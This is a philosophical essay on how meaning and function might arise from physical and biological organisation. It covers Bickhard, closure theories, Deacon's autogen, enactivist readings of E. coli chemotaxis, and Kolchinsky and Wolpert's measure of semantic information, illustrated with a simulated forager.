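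Rising air keeps the flame alight, and a pool of melted wax may flood the wick and put it out. Both are physical facts. We can say that the air has a function and the flood has none only if we measure both against the flame's staying alight. Bickhard says in a note that functions are useful relative to stability, but that stability is not itself normative, meaning that it does not by itself set a standard of right and wrong. So we can say that if the flame is to continue, air must flow, but we can equally say that if it is to go out, something must starve or cool it.

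Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, offer a reason to prefer the first conditional, at least for organisms. Because an organism must behave in certain ways to keep existing, they take the conditions of its existence to be its own norms. This improves on the heater example, where the standard came from the owner, but it still doesn't show that ceasing to exist is a failure rather than just something that happens.

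Bickhard also tries to answer David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". The usual version assumes that we can define any new term in a conclusion using the terms in the premises, and then replace it with them. Factual premises could then yield only factual conclusions. Bickhard replies that some definitions do not allow this replacement. The axioms of geometry, for example, define "point" and "line" together, through their relations, and supply no phrase to replace either word. If he is right, this argument does not show that norms cannot arise from facts, but we would still need an argument that the flame's norms do.

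### From function to representation

A candle flame cannot switch to another activity when its wax runs out, but a bacterium can keep swimming while the sugar around it increases and tumble when it decreases. Bickhard calls a system recursively self-maintenant if it can switch activities in this way, because it maintains its ability to maintain itself as conditions change.

Swimming helps the bacterium only in some surroundings. Bickhard argues that when it starts to swim, it implicitly presupposes that it is in surroundings where swimming helps. He takes this presupposition, which can be false, to be the simplest form of representation.

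When a fly passes a frog, the frog enters some internal state. For Bickhard, this state has no content yet, since it only distinguishes one kind of situation from another. Content arises when the state makes the frog ready to flick its tongue at that spot and eat, because this readiness implies that flicking and eating will work there. If the object is a pebble, that implication is false. The frog can also register the failure, because what happens next is not what its nervous system was prepared for.

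Causal theories had difficulty with the word "gold" because it has causal links to much besides the metal. Bickhard's account doesn't have to pick out one cause from many, because it takes content to concern what will happen next. He extends the account to objects by linking possible actions together. For a child, a block is a set of ways to look at it and turn it over, which remain available after the child puts it in the toy box.

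The argument needs more than physics at two points. Physics shows that swimming helps a bacterium only under certain conditions, but burning also helps a flame only where there is oxygen, and nobody thinks the flame presupposes oxygen. Bickhard would answer that the flame cannot switch between activities. A coin-sorting machine can, yet he would not credit it with representations of its own because it does not maintain itself. His account therefore requires that self-maintenance and switching produce content together, though neither does so alone. Bickhard insists that new arrangements of parts can have new properties, but this shows only that content could arise in this way.

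The other gap concerns falsity. Suppose a frog swallows a poisonous insect. Everything the frog was ready for happens, but it dies an hour later. Its readiness was false if the standard is whether the act helped to maintain the frog, and true if the standard is whether events took the expected course. Bickhard uses both standards. Under the first, the frog may never be able to detect its error. Under the second, a machine that compares its predictions with the results would seem to qualify, even with nothing at stake.

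### Hurricanes and convection cells

A candle that burns 6 grams of wax an hour releases roughly 75 watts, more than three times the power a human brain uses, and irreversibly turns the wax into water vapour and carbon dioxide. If energy flow and irreversibility were enough for meaning, the candle should have a lot of it. But as *Living systems* points out, we do not say that a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence.

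Hurricanes and convection cells are other examples. A hurricane takes heat from a warm sea, and its winds speed up the evaporation that feeds it. Convection cells form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. When the temperature difference is small, heat spreads through random collisions between molecules. Above a threshold, hundreds of millions of molecules begin to circulate together, and the pattern lasts as long as the heating does.

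Swenson (2023), in *A grand unified theory for the unification of physics, life, information*, puts convection cells and living things in one class of systems that maintain themselves by using up differences in their surroundings, such as a difference in temperature. Villalobos, Frick and Vicencio-Jimenez (2022), in *Autopoiesis, Thermodynamics, and the Natural Drift of Living Beings*, also ground their theory of life in thermodynamics, but they deny that organisms have purposes. They reason that scientists do not attribute purposes to rivers or volcanoes, and that organisms are natural systems too. This follows only if organisms resemble rivers in the respects relevant to purpose, which is the point in dispute. Still, writers who agree that life depends on energy flow disagree about whether organisms have purposes, so energy flow can hardly settle that question, and it is too weak to be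 a sufficient condition for meaning.

Bickhard can accept this, since on his account the flame has functions but no representations. But his line between the flame and the bacterium depends on what counts as switching. A wildfire spreads quickly through dry grass and dies down at a marsh, so its behaviour also varies with its surroundings. The best reason to say that only the bacterium switches is that it has a mechanism, separate from the one that propels it, whose state varies with the sugar and controls the swimming. In the wildfire, the damp acts directly on the burning. Measuring the heat would not reveal this difference in how the parts are arranged. Bickhard's account of function still rests partly on thermodynamics, but his account of representation depends on organisation as well.

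### Constraints that produce one another

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, instead distinguish systems by whether they build the structures that direct their work. Hot gas in an engine does useful work only because a cylinder and piston direct its expansion. The engine does not make its cylinder, but a cell uses some of its work to build the structures that play the same role.

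They call such a structure a constraint. Over the time a process takes, a constraint must change how the process goes, while the features that cause this change stay the same. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and emerges from it unchanged, so it is a constraint on that reaction. Over longer periods enzymes decay, and the cell has to replace them. If another constraint directs the process that makes the replacement, the enzyme depends on that constraint.

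A set of constraints is closed when each member depends directly on another member and helps produce another. The set must also not divide into two separate closed sets. Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five abstract constraints, three of which form a closed set. A much simplified cell living in a hollow in a rock could have the same pattern.

| Constraint | What it does | What helps to produce it |
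|---|---|---|
| Rock hollow | Keeps nutrients near the cell | Nothing in the cell |
| Membrane | Holds the parts of ribosomes together so that they can assemble | Enzymes |
| Ribosomes | Link amino acids into enzymes | Membrane |
| Enzymes | Speed up the making of membrane molecules | Ribosomes |
| Slime on the rock | Slows the water flowing past | Enzymes |

The membrane, ribosomes and enzymes form the closed set. If any one of them were missing, the other two would eventually decay and nothing would replace them. The hollow supports the cell but is not in the set, because the cell does not produce it. The slime is also excluded because, although the cell produces it, no part of the cell depends on it.

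The water cycle is not closed in this sense, although rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea and the sea feeds the clouds. Each stage turns into the next, but the cycle does not produce the slope of the land, which directs the flow. A river does deepen its bed, though Mossio and Bich note that the water would circulate without this deepening.

Mossio and Bich report a continuing dispute over whether flames, hurricanes and convection cells constrain themselves or whether outside conditions fully determine their behaviour. They concede that if a flame does constrain itself, it is teleological, or directed towards an end, in a minimal sense. But it would produce only one constraint, its overall pattern, so it would have no closure and its parts would have no functions. Bickhard, by contrast, holds that the rising air does serve a function.

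Closure is now defined by a system's organisation rather than its thermodynamics. According to Montévil and Mossio, constraints direct flows of energy and matter without contributing any of their own over the relevant period, so a description of the flows alone would leave out the constraints. Thermodynamics explains why the parts decay and why rebuilding them takes energy, but not which systems have closure.

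Closure theories separate living from non-living things less securely than they seem to. García-Valdecasas (2021) objects in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that autocatalysis, in which chemicals speed up their own production, already has the defining features of autopoiesis, the idea from which closure theories descend. Mossio and Bich know of no clear non-living case of closure and say that any chemistry that achieved it would be at the edge of biology. That comes close to restricting closure to life by definition. They also accept that ecosystems may have closure, in which case a forest would have ends of its own.

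Even if the boundary is sound, closure gives a system functions but not content. The enzymes in the table have functions and can fail to perform them, but they are not about anything. Mossio, who also developed the theory with the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, uses it to explain purpose and function. A theory of meaning would have to add something like Bickhard's presuppositions.

### The autogen

In *How Molecules Became Signs*, Deacon (2021) tries to supply the missing step with a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen. Nobody had made one when he described it, but each half uses familiar chemistry.

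1. Two catalysts, molecules that speed up reactions without being used up, each help to make the other from raw materials nearby.
2. One of the reactions also yields a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, like the protein coat of a virus.
3. The shell tends to form where the by-product is concentrated, so it encloses some of the catalysts. The raw materials inside run out, and the reactions stop.
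4. If something breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out. Where there are raw materials, they start reacting again and a new shell forms, or sometimes two.

The reactions supply the shell's building blocks, and the shell stops the catalysts from drifting apart. The autogen thus preserves its capacity to rebuild itself, which Deacon says a flame does not do. He treats a break in the shell as a sign and the repair as its interpretation. In *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System*, a reply to critics, Deacon (2023) adds that the break represents the autogen's possible non-existence.

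This seems to read too much into the chemistry. The simplest autogen responds to every break in the same way, so it cannot mistake one kind for another. The repair fails if there are no raw materials nearby, but nothing in the autogen indicated that there would be any.

A second version is more likely to open where it can rebuild, because raw materials stick to the outside of its shell and make it more fragile as they accumulate. Deacon treats the shell's fragility as a sign of how suitable the surroundings are. But if a useless molecule of similar shape stuck to the shell, the sign would be misleading, and the autogen might open where it could not rebuild. In a third version, a molecule like RNA holds the catalysts in a useful order, and Deacon suggests that genetic information began this way.

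The cognitive scientist Tom Froese objects that an autogen only reacts to outside disturbance. Deacon replies that dormant seeds and spores also wait for an outside trigger. He argues that the constraints directing the work must come from the system itself, wherever the energy comes from. He too has therefore moved to a criterion based on organisation. A closed autogen hardly fits Bickhard's description of a far-from-equilibrium process. Like an atom and unlike a flame, it can sit inert with no supply of energy until something hits it hard enough to break it.

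Deacon's account of the second autogen also relies on evolutionary history, which Bickhard wanted to do without. Deacon says the shell's fragility came to match its surroundings through natural selection, because autogens that opened in the right places left more copies. If an autogen with the same shell had formed by chance yesterday, its shell would weaken in the same places. Bickhard could still say that opening in the wrong place was an error, because the autogen would fall apart. On Millikan's view, the weakening would not be a sign of anything, because no ancestor had benefited from it.

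## A bacterium in a sugar gradient: meaning from metabolism

A bacterium swimming towards sugar was Bickhard's simplest example of a system that can be wrong. Unlike a flame or an autogen, a bacterium is alive, and a school of thought called enactivism holds that meaning begins with life. Enactivists argue that an organism has to keep rebuilding itself, so some things around it are good for it and others bad. When an organism treats things as good or bad for it, they call this sense-making. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test of the argument because biologists can describe its search for food almost molecule by molecule.

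### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims by turning six to eight corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, ending up pointing in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres, more than 15 times the cell's length, and a tumble takes about a tenth of a second. The cell cannot choose its new direction. It moves towards food because it tumbles less often while the concentration of food around it is rising, which makes runs in that direction last longer. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals chemotaxis.

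A cell this small cannot compare the concentration at its front and back while swimming, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains. It compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes the mechanism:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind particular chemicals. One kind binds the amino acid serine and another binds aspartate. A third detects the sugars galactose and ribose with the help of proteins that pick up the sugar first.
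2. An enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. When CheY carries a phosphate, it can bind to a flagellar motor and turn it clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
3. When a receptor binds an attractant, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps running.
4. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags return CheA to its usual activity. If the concentration falls, a different enzyme removes them.

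The methyl groups act as a memory. Binding follows the present concentration, but methylation lags about four seconds behind, so CheA's activity depends on the difference between present and recent conditions. When sugar is evenly spread, methylation catches up and the cell tumbles at its normal rate, whatever the concentration. A much longer memory wouldn't help much, because collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by up to 90 degrees in ten seconds.

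### From metabolism to need

Nothing in this chemical description refers to meaning. The enactive argument for adding it starts with the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that metabolism sets living things apart. An organism lasts only by replacing its matter, unlike a stone, which lasts because its matter stays in place. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote Jonas as writing that an organism keeps its identity "exactly by not keeping the same matter". It always needs new matter, though no particular atom. Jonas infers that even the simplest organism has needs, and that these needs give it a point of view from which its surroundings matter.

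A flame, like an organism, replaces its matter. Koutroufinis (2021) discusses flames and whirlpools for this reason in *Toward a Logic of the Organism*, and holds that an organism differs from lifeless things because it actively causes and controls its own changes. This difference may explain why only organisms have a metabolism, but it does not explain why having a metabolism gives an organism a point of view.

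Jonas supports that step by arguing that people know from their own experience what it is to want to go on living, and recognise the same striving when they see a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical. "Life can only be known by life", he writes. But people who watch a film of moving triangles also readily describe them as chasing and fleeing. Such recognition may explain why people think bacteria have purposes, but it is weak evidence that they do.

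### How sugar becomes food

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of what it means for an organism to make itself. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which must continually regenerate the network and mark the system off as a unit, as a cell's membrane does.

At first Maturana and Varela denied that autopoiesis gives a cell any purpose, and called living things "purposeless systems" (quoted by Villalobos and colleagues). Varela later changed his mind, and in 1991 he wrote that sucrose has no significance as food until a bacterium swims towards it and its metabolism uses the sugar to keep the cell going. The significance depends on the organism as well as the molecule. For instance, the common laboratory strain K-12 of *E. coli* cannot digest sucrose, so sucrose is not food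 for it.

Weber and Varela turn this observation into a theory. They distinguish an organism's environment, which is everything that affects it physically, from its world, which is those things as they matter to its survival. They argue that a system that produces itself has the purpose of maintaining itself, and that this purpose makes things in its environment attractive or repellent. The account of self-production is the same as in the 1970s, but Varela had changed his interpretation of it. Someone could accept every fact about the cell and still hold his earlier view.

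Di Paolo (2005) points out in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that self-production is all or nothing. A cell in rich broth and a cell in broth that will run out in an hour are both producing themselves now, so self-production alone gives no reason to say that one is better off. Yet a bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient seems to treat more sugar as better than less. Di Paolo therefore adds a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards or away from the limit at which it would fall apart, and it acts to stay within that limit. Thompson (2011), an enactivist philosopher, accepts this addition and argues that bare self-production is not enough even for life.

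Adaptivity shows how a cell could treat some conditions as better than others, but Barrett argues that it leaves the enactive idea of value ambiguous. Varela's earlier framework was proscriptive, meaning that it ruled out whatever would destroy the organism and permitted everything else. A bacterium's need to avoid starving does not by itself give it a reason to prefer one safe place over another because it is slightly richer.

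### Precariousness

Enactivists also require an organism to be precarious, which means that its processes would stop if the rest of the system did not sustain them. A bacterium's enzymes break down, and only a working metabolism can replace them. The calculations of a computer with a guaranteed power supply, by contrast, neither generate its electricity nor repair its chips, and the chips can sit switched off for years without harm. A wrong answer does not threaten the machine. Enactivists conclude that nothing matters to such a machine.

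The bacterium differs from the computer because its parts need one another in order to last, whether or not its supplies are guaranteed. Microbiologists can grow bacteria in a vessel while a pump supplies fresh broth for months. These bacteria don't have to search for food, but they are still precarious, because they must build their own enzymes and membranes from the broth. An unreliable power supply would make the computer's future uncertain, but its parts would still not need one another in order to last.

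It is less clear why precariousness should matter to content. If the state of a receptor in an ordinary bacterium is about sugar, it is hard to see why it would stop being about sugar in a bacterium whose proteins never decayed but whose receptors, memory and flagella worked exactly as before. An enactivist could reply that sugar would matter less to the durable cell. That seems right, but whether sugar matters to a cell is a different question from whether the cell has a state about sugar, even though the word "meaning" covers both.

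### The genetic code as a symbol system

Jonas and Varela wrote about needs and food, not symbols. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, connected the theory of autopoiesis to a part of the symbol-grounding problem that Harnad had left aside. Harnad asked how a symbol gets its meaning. Thompson also asked what makes a physical object a symbol, and his argument about cells addresses the second question.

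He was replying to a second argument by Searle, from the early 1990s, that nothing is a symbol by its own nature. Symbols are defined by their form, and an observer has to decide which physical differences count as differences in form. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 because people treat it as a 1. If this is true of every symbol, scientists can choose to describe the brain as a computer but cannot discover that it is one.

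Thompson's counterexample is the genetic code. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and a group of three units, or triplet, specifies an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. The triplet AAG, for example, specifies lysine in organisms from bacteria to humans. The code has several features of a symbol system:

- It is arbitrary, since a code in which AAG specified glycine would apparently work just as well.
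- The triplets can combine in a vast number of sequences.
- Small physical differences between two copies of AAG do not affect what they specify.

Following the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, Thompson argues that the cell writes its own messages when it makes DNA and reads them when it makes proteins, with no observer assigning the genetic code.

The code works only inside a functioning metabolism. A cell needs proteins to read the DNA that specifies them, and it needs the right internal conditions, which those proteins help to maintain. The code specifies the order of the amino acids, but physical forces then fold the chain into a working enzyme without further instructions. Thompson concludes that symbols can arise from a system's own activity, and that we cannot separate them from that activity the way we separate software from hardware. He therefore doubts that a purely computational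 system could be alive, though he allows that life might exist in other physical materials.

This is a good reply to Searle's claim that every symbol depends on an observer, but it does not give the triplet much meaning. Thompson says that calling AAG a symbol for lysine abbreviates a long, reliable chain of chemical events. When a cell sometimes inserts the wrong amino acid, that is also a chain of chemical events, and its rarity does not make it an error. We could call it an error because the faulty protein harms the cell, but that standard comes from the cell's survival, not from the code.

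The argument also doesn't show that symbols require metabolism. Thompson's general requirement is autonomy, which a system has if its processes form a network that generates and sustains itself. He reports the view that the nervous system is autonomous but not autopoietic. He offers adaptive resonance theory as a promising model of how symbols might form in the brain. It is a design for artificial neural networks that can sort inputs into stable categories without a teacher, and these networks have no metabolism.

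### Swimming towards useless sugar

Di Paolo's account of adaptivity would be circular if a cell had to represent conditions as improving to respond to their improvement. The receptors and methyl groups of *E. coli* avoid this problem because they work by cause and effect alone. But this leaves open whether they respond to the cell's own condition or only to chemicals outside it.

The biochemist Julius Adler investigated this at the University of Wisconsin in the 1960s. Many scientists then thought that bacteria responded to the benefit they got from a chemical. Adler's group filled a thin glass tube with a chemical solution, placed it among swimming bacteria and counted how many entered. Some of his most useful mutants came from his earlier research on how *E. coli* uses galactose, according to a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2025).

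Adler's 1969 results were strong evidence against the benefit theory. Mutants that could not metabolise galactose, or even take it up efficiently, still swam towards it. Normal cells swam towards similar molecules that they could not use as food. Some chemicals that the cells metabolised well did not attract them, and other mutants could metabolise a chemical but no longer swam towards it. Chemicals with similar structures also competed with one another as attractants, while unrelated ones did not, as expected if each group shared a receptor. He concluded that metabolising a chemical was neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction.

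Varela's sentence about sucrose mentions both swimming towards the molecule and using it. Adler's mutants swam towards galactose without using it. By Varela's standard, galactose was not food for these cells, yet their receptors and flagella responded to it in the usual way. Metabolism built the receptors, but it did not control what they responded to from moment to moment.

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews later evidence of a closer connection between chemotaxis and metabolism. In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, molecules that merely resemble a food do not attract the cells, and blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the response to that attractant but not to others. The chemicals that best support growth are also the strongest attractants. Even in *E. coli*, attraction to proline, succinate and oxygen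 appears to depend on metabolism. Adler had used glycerol as an example of a food that does not attract *E. coli*, but a later group found that it does, at similar concentrations.

*Bacterial aerotaxis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how *E. coli* swims towards oxygen without a receptor that binds it. The receptor Aer carries FAD, a molecule whose chemical state changes with the reactions that supply the cell's energy. Another receptor, Tsr, responds to the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the membrane that drives the flagella. Both act on the same CheA and CheY proteins as the sugar receptors. *E. coli* therefore senses its own energy supply as well as chemicals outside the cell.

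Egbert and his co-authors also simulated a cell with no special sensors. One reaction combines an energy source and a raw material to make a catalyst, which speeds up the same reaction and gradually decays. The more catalyst the cell contains, the more often it tumbles, so a starved cell keeps running and a well-fed one stays roughly where it is. This simple mechanism gathers the simulated cells where the resources are. The simulation shows that metabolism could guide movement by itself, but it doesn't show that any real bacterium works this way.

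This simulated cell fits the enactive account better than Adler's mutants do, because its movements depend on how well its metabolism is doing. A useless lookalike would not stop the cell, since the lookalike would produce no catalyst. But the cell also has much less room for error, because the amount of catalyst is part of the state of the metabolism and can hardly misrepresent it. A galactose receptor can mislead *E. coli* because it responds to something other than the cell's condition. If content requires the possibility of error, tying a state more closely to metabolism may make it less likely to have content.

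### Sugar, energy or survival?

Suppose a galactose receptor has just started suppressing tumbles more strongly. We might say its state is about galactose, food, what will help the cell survive, or any molecule that fits the receptor's helper protein. These descriptions agree when a normal cell approaches ordinary galactose, but they differ in other cases.

| What the state is about | Normal cell, useless lookalike | Mutant that cannot use galactose, real galactose | Normal cell, galactose mixed with an undetected poison |
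|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules that fit | Right | Right | Right |
| Galactose | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Food this cell can use | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| What helps this cell survive | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The cell swims towards the molecules in every case, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which row is correct. We cannot tell from its present metabolism either. Metabolism determines whether the cell benefits, but we can call the state wrong for lack of benefit only if we have already decided that the state is about benefit.

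Finding out what a sensor responds to partly helps to identify what its state is about. Some bacteria have receptors that bind oxygen directly, whereas Aer follows the energy reactions that oxygen affects. Both kinds of cell may swim towards an air bubble, but it is more natural to say that Aer's state is about energy. Tsr is harder to interpret because, besides serine and the proton motive force, it responds to acidity, temperature, blue light and a signalling molecule that bacteria release. If its state is about whatever causes it, then it is about all of these unrelated things.

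An enactivist might choose the bottom row and say that all these signals just mean to the cell that conditions are getting better or worse. CheY is a reasonable candidate for such a signal, since every receptor affects the flagella through it. But then the cell has no state about sugar in particular. The enactivist also has to explain why a signal that affects only swimming is about survival as a whole, when the cell might be about to die from something none of its receptors detects.

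### Directed at sugar without being right or wrong

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their view radical enactivism, avoid this difficulty by denying that a bacterium has content. Schlicht (2018) sets out their position in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* They hold that an organism can be directed at something, as *E. coli* is when it climbs a sugar gradient, without an internal state that represents it. Content requires conditions under which it would be correct, and they think these arise only with language and shared social practices.

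They argue against other theories that a reliable connection to the world does not supply such conditions. The number of rings in a tree depends on its age, and a forester can use them to work out how old it is, but the rings are not a claim about its age. A false ring formed after a drought might mislead the forester, but the tree has not made a mistake. Hutto and Myin would say the same about the receptors of *E. coli*. When a useless lookalike attracts the cell, the cell wastes its effort, but it has not judged falsely that food is near.

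In a review that Schlicht quotes, Thompson replies that Hutto and Myin build correctness conditions into the idea of content from the start. He draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, for a kind of content that is not a claim that something is so. On the broader enactive view, sugar has significance for the bacterium in the way that a cold wind is unpleasant to a walker, and that unpleasantness is neither true nor false.

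The comparison makes it easier to see how something can matter without being represented. But it is persuasive partly because the walker has feelings, and nothing in the chemistry of *E. coli* shows that the bacterium feels anything. The reply also limits what metabolism can explain. People can use the word "sugar" to say something false, and a theory of symbol grounding has to explain how. If the bacterium's meaning has no correctness conditions, metabolism might explain why symbols matter to an organism, but it could not by itself explain how they come to be true or false.

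Schlicht separates directedness from representation without accepting the rest of radical enactivism. In his view, whole organisms are directed at things, while mental states and the mechanisms behind them represent. A creature with no representations can be directed only at things that exist, so a bacterium attracted to a sugar lookalike is directed at the lookalike, not at absent sugar. Schlicht also objects to attributing cognition to all living things, because cognitive science would then have the same subject matter as biology, and the definition of cognition might rule out artificial intelligence. Since he denies that the bacterium has representations, he can place the boundary of cognition somewhere other than at life.

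### Selection and a bacterium made by chance

Teleosemantics can keep correctness conditions for *E. coli* because it derives them from past selection. Ancestors with galactose receptors reached more food and left more descendants, so the receptors' function is to guide the cell to food. When a molecule that resembles galactose triggers the receptor, the resulting state is wrong because it fails to guide the cell to food, which is the effect that earlier states of its kind were selected for.

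Supporters of the theory disagree among themselves about what a simple state is about, and the standard example is another bacterium. Some bacteria contain chains of magnetic crystals that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so a bacterium that follows it north also swims down, away from oxygen that would harm it. The philosopher Fred Dretske asked whether the crystals' alignment is about the magnetic field or about oxygen-poor water. Ruth Millikan chose the water, because reaching it made the swimming useful. Karen Neander argued that content depends on what a sensory system was selected to respond to, which favours the field.

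Applied to *E. coli*, Millikan's approach suggests that the receptor's state is about food, while Neander's suggests that it is about galactose. Both can count the response to a lookalike as an error. Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot favour one of two descriptions over the other if both always applied to the same things in the past. If the ancestors of *E. coli* never met the lookalike, selection would have favoured a detector of galactose and a detector of galactose-or-lookalike equally. A defender can answer that only the galactose ever fed the cells. This answer works better for "food" than for "galactose", since any other sugar that fitted the receptor and fed the cell would have been just as useful.

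Teleosemantics and enactivism differ most sharply over a bacterium with no past. Suppose that an exact copy of a living *E. coli* cell forms by accident in a pond. The copy climbs sugar gradients, digests what it finds and divides. An enactivist would say that it makes sense of its surroundings from the start, because it produces itself, regulates its condition and would soon die if it stopped. A teleosemanticist would say that its receptors have no function yet, like the kidneys of Millikan's chance lion, so their states are about nothing and a molecule that resembles sugar cannot make them misrepresent anything. Its descendants' receptors could acquire functions once selection began to favour the cells whose receptors worked, even if the receptors never changed.

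Hutto and Myin also use past selection, but only to explain what an organism is directed at. On their view, the copy would seem to lack both directedness and content.

Millikan presents her theory as an account of what functions actually are, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O, and does not think intuitions about wildly improbable creatures can refute it. Still, the sugar keeps the copy alive just as it does the original, and it would be odd to deny that the copy needs it. The enactive verdict is more convincing as a claim about need than as a claim about content, because we still cannot tell from the copy's present chemistry which row of the table applies.

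Selection can also occur without metabolism. Engineers have evolved control programs for robots by repeatedly copying the most successful ones with small random changes. According to teleosemantics, a state of such a program could be about an obstacle, since the program may have been copied because it detected obstacles. An enactivist would answer that the program has nothing to lose in a collision, and that the engineers, not the program, decided what counted as success.

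## A simulated forager: measuring the information that survival depends on

Enactivists hold that things mean something to an organism when they affect its survival, but they do not measure how much of what the organism senses has this kind of meaning. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure this. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing.

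Information in the usual technical sense, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is correlation. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A footprint has mutual information with a shoe whether or not it matters to anyone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call such correlations syntactic information, and count as semantic only the part that a system's survival depends on. If a system has one bit of information about which of two places holds food, and 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival, only the bit about food is semantic.

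### Scrambling what a system knows

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment. Choose a timescale, and a starting distribution that gives the probability of each combination of system state and environment state.
2. Choose a measure of viability, the degree to which the system still exists at the end of that time.
3. Scramble some of the correlation between system and environment by lumping environment states together, so that the system's state no longer distinguishes between them. Then let events run and measure viability again.
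4. Try every way of lumping the states, and find the one that keeps viability unchanged with the fewest bits of correlation. Those bits are the semantic information.

The information/viability curve plots the highest viability that each number of bits allows. The viability value of the information is the difference in viability between scrambling none of it and scrambling all of it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as negative entropy, V = Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each state the system might be in at the end. They chose this measure because very few of the possible arrangements of a body's atoms are living ones. For *E. coli*, one estimate puts the ratio of possible to living arrangements at about 2 to the power 46,000,000. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be alive. However, a system can have low entropy without being alive. Low entropy also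 doesn't show that a system has kept its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have it. The probability of being in a living arrangement would be a more direct measure, but nobody can list the living arrangements of even a bacterium.

### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the idea with three cases. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them more likely to crumble within a year. Moving hurricanes to other places with warm sea and cool air above it leaves them about as strong an hour later as they would have been otherwise. But a bird that has hidden food in a forest, and remembers where, is more likely to die within a year if someone moves it to another forest. The bird's information therefore has a high viability value, while the information that rocks and hurricanes have is worth little by this measure.

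This improves on energy flow, which does not distinguish hurricanes from organisms. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky co-wrote, argues that using semantic information is one of the most distinctive features of life.

But the contrast depends on the starting distribution. The hurricanes survive because they move only to places that suit hurricanes. Suppose instead that 50 candles are burning in open jars and 50 unlit candles are in sealed jars, and that viability is the chance that a candle is alight an hour later. Swapping the jars at random leaves about 25 burning candles in sealed jars, where they soon go out, and the unlit candles do not relight in open ones. The proportion alight falls from a half to a quarter. The correlation between burning and having air is one bit, and losing any of it lowers the proportion alight. The flames therefore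 have one bit of semantic information about air by the definition, so the condition seems too weak.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure, observed semantic information, avoids this result. The first, stored semantic information, starts from the correlations present at the beginning. The second starts from transfer entropy, which is how much knowing the environment's present state helps us predict the system's next state when we already know the system's present state. If a candle is burning, we already know that its jar is open and that it will stay alight, so the transfer entropy is zero. But the bird's memory of where it hid its food is stored information, so the second measure cannot simply replace the first.

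### Five places to find food

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the stored measure with a simulated agent in a row of five positions. The agent starts in the middle, fully fed. One piece of food is equally likely to be in any of the five positions, and the agent has an internal record of the food's location, called a target, which is always correct at the start. At each step the agent moves towards its target, and it eats if the food is no more than one position away. After five steps without eating, it dies.

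The target distinguishes five equally likely possibilities, so the mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But if the food is in position 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it without moving, so knowing which of the three it is makes no difference. The agent needs to distinguish only the left end, the middle three positions and the right end, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The semantic information is the entropy of this distribution:

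−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits

Dividing 1.37 by 2.32 gives a semantic efficiency of about 0.6. The remaining 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent.

Scrambling everything makes the target random. When the food is at one of the ends, which happens 40 percent of the time, a random target leads the agent close enough to eat in only two cases out of five, so about a quarter of the agents starve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate that viability falls by 22.1 bits. This figure depends heavily on their assumption that being dead has 100 bits of entropy, which they chose because there are many more ways of being dead than alive. If they had assigned 50 bits, the loss would have been roughly half as large, but the 1.37 bits would not have changed.

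Dividing 22.1 by 2.32 gives a ratio of about 9.5, which they call the thermodynamic multiplier. It compares the benefit of the information with the least work needed to acquire it, which is kT ln 2 per bit, equal to Landauer's bound. For real food the ratio can be far larger. In another of their examples, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places. Knowing which is worth half a million joules on average, enough at room temperature to reduce the system's entropy by about 10²⁶ bits.

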